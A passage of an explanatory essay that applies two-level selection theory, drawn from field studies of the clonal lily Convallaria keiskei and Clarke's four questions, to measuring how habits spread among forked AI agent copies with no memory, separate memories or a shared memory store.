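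Measuring both levels in real plants takes a lot of work. Araki, Shimatani and Ohara (2023), in *Genet dynamics and its variation among genets of a clonal plant*, studied *Convallaria keiskei*, an East Asian lily of the valley that spreads by underground stems. Their plot in a Hokkaido windbreak forest was 28 metres long and 2 metres wide. They needed three kinds of data:

- They marked every shoot, measured its leaves and returned each summer from 2005 to 2007 to see which had survived.
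- They used six genetic markers to sort 2,021 ramets into 28 genets. Four genets had most of the ramets, and nineteen had only one each.
- They dug up part of the plot to see which ramet had produced which. This yielded 515 separate fragments, because the stems between ramets gradually rot.

From these records they estimated how often ramets of each size and position survived, grew and produced new ramets. For three of the large genets, they could combine these estimates into a growth rate, the factor by which the genet's ramets would multiply each year if conditions stayed the same.

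| Genet | Estimated yearly growth | Actual change in ramets, 2006 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| e-1 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| e-2 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| e-3 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

At the estimated rates, e-1 would more than triple in ten years, while e-2 would grow by about a fifth. The difference came mainly from how often ramets produced new ones, and much less from survival or changes in size. Ramets in the middle of a fragment rarely produced a new branch, but without that branching the three growth rates would have been 4.7% to 9.0% lower. Counting only genets would have given three at the start and three at the end.

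The study gives good evidence that neighbouring genets can differ in growth, since the interval for e-1 did not overlap with the other two. The size of the estimates is less certain because none of the three genets gained ramets between 2006 and 2007, although they ranked in the same order as the estimates. The analysis left out the birth and death of genets, so it measures only their growth. The researchers suggest that differences in age or environment, as well as in genes, may have contributed, so the growth rates don't by themselves show selection on an inherited trait.

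Ramets can also differ within a genet. Araki, Shimatani and Ohara (2009), in *Dynamics of distribution and performance of ramets constructing genets*, sorted 580 samples of the same species into 38 genotypes and found signs that size varied both among the ramets of one genet and among genets. Using such data in the two-level equation would require a trait measured in each ramet and evidence that new ramets inherit it.

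### Four questions and a procedure for agents

Clarke proposes to settle the botanists' dispute by asking four questions about any group of living things. Does it contain differences in fitness that are heritable but not genetic? Does it contain genetic differences? Do the genetic differences affect fitness? Are they heritable in the long term? If some mechanism makes any of the answers "no", we don't need to count the group's parts separately.

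Her example of a heritable difference that isn't genetic is the Norfolk Island pine. Its cuttings grow upright or sideways, depending on which kind of shoot they came from, although their genes are the same. For agents that share weights, the questions about fitness and long-term inheritance have to cover notes as well.

Clarke recommends looking for mechanisms, such as a single-cell stage, because no botanist can monitor the genes of every cell in a plant. An operator can also look for mechanisms, for instance by checking which agents have permission to write to memory, but with a log of forks and deletions, the operator can measure selection directly too. The following procedure applies Clarke's questions to agents by analogy.

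1. Choose the habit to study, the founding event that defines a clone, the population of copies to include and the length of time. Decide what will count as a descendant.
2. List everything that a fork inherits, including weights, instructions, conversation history and notes. Check whether copies of the same clone differ in any of it.
3. Give the copies the same test, and test their forks later, to find out whether differences in the habit last for the whole period.
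4. Compare how often copies with different habits survive and get forked. Assign tasks and budgets at random if possible, so that a habit doesn't get credit for an easy job.
5. Repeat the last three steps for whole clones. Find out whether they differ, whether the differences last, and whether they affect which clones grow, survive or found new ones.
6. Put the results into the two-level equation. If one term is close to zero, counting at the other level will do for that habit and period. If neither is, report both.

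The last step has to allow for luck. Gardner explains that biologists who want to exclude chance use each unit's *expected* fitness instead of its actual number of descendants. A researcher can estimate expected fitness only from many units or many rounds. Comparing one sharing clone with one hoarding clone is not enough, because the sharing clone has an even chance of growing faster by luck alone. With three clones of each kind, the chance that all three sharing clones outgrow all three hoarding clones by luck is 1 in 20.

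Counting genets doesn't show how strongly chance affects a population either. *Effective population size in a partially clonal plant is not predicted by the number of genetic individuals* compared two populations of a long-lived plant. The one with fewer ramets and genets had more genetic diversity and a larger effective population size, a measure of how well a population resists random loss of variation. Its numbers had been stable, while the other population had once shrunk to very few plants. The history of a set of agents could matter in the same way, for example if an operator once deleted all but three of them.

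### Copies with no memory

Suppose ten copies have the same weights and instructions and no persistent memory, and each fork starts with an empty conversation. In one week, five happen to run all the tests and five don't. The operator likes the careful work and forks those five once each, so each becomes two copies. With *z* = 1 for a copy that ran all the tests, the selection term is +0.25. But each copy's next session is again equally likely to be careful or hasty, so the transmission term is −0.25 and the total change is zero.

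The operator has selected copies without changing what later copies do, so there is no reason to track each copy's fitness separately. Clones can still differ if they have different weights or instructions. The data needed are a hash of each copy's weights and instructions, a check that no copy can write anything its forks will read, and the number of copies in each clone at the start and end.

### Copies with separate memories

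If each copy has its own notes and its forks inherit them, selection can act within clones as well as between them, as it does among the sharers and hoarders. Neither the per-copy nor the per-clone count is enough alone unless measurements show that the within-clone or between-clone term is negligible.

This case needs the most data. The published records for the *Convallaria* study, *Genet dynamics and its variation among genets of a clonal plant* (2022), are a useful model. They list each ramet's genotype, the year it first appeared, and the number and size of its leaves in each census. A similar table for agents would list each copy's starting date, parent, clone and weights, with a saved version of its notes. It would also need the copy's tasks and computing time, its score on a common test, the number of times someone forked it and its deletion date. Recording which copies share a budget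 is just as important, because their success may depend on the group they share it with rather than on their clone.

If the records show that hoarders gain within clones and lose between them, the operator can discourage hoarding in several ways. Separate budgets would stop hoarders from taking computing time from their neighbours. Letting successful clones expand would preserve the advantage of sharing. Returning every clone to the same size would remove that advantage.

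### Copies with one common memory

Now suppose ten copies read and write the same notes. Two have learned to run all the tests, and one of them records this in the notes. The next day all ten run all the tests, so the share of copies that do this has risen from 20% to 100%. No copy was forked or deleted, so each has a fitness of 1. The selection term is therefore zero, and the whole change of 0.8 comes from transmission.

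The result depends on what counts as a descendant. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the two-level equation to a computer simulation in which strategies for using resources spread. It counts an agent as a descendant if it inherited a trait biologically or acquired it by imitation. By that rule, all ten careful copies descend from the two that were careful first. Those two have an average fitness of 5 and the other eight have zero, so the same change of 0.8 now appears as selection.

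Both calculations are correct. The first shows which agents are multiplying, and the second shows which habits are spreading. Switching between them halfway through a study would make the results meaningless.

If descent means forking, copies that stay synchronized with a shared store have little lasting variation among them, so the store and the agents that use it are the better unit. Selection can then act between stores if an operator runs several and expands the ones whose agents do well. The agents that use a store may come from more than one memory clone, and grouping them by founding event would then again put them in the wrong groups.

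To check that the copies stay synchronized, an investigator needs to know which version of the notes each one has loaded, when it loaded them and whether it also has private notes. Giving every copy the same test after an update would show whether they act on what they have read. The investigator also needs a record of who added each note to the store or removed it. If only a limited number of notes fit into an agent's context, some may last because agents keep using them while others disappear. The notes would then be the units to count, even though the number of agents stayed the same.
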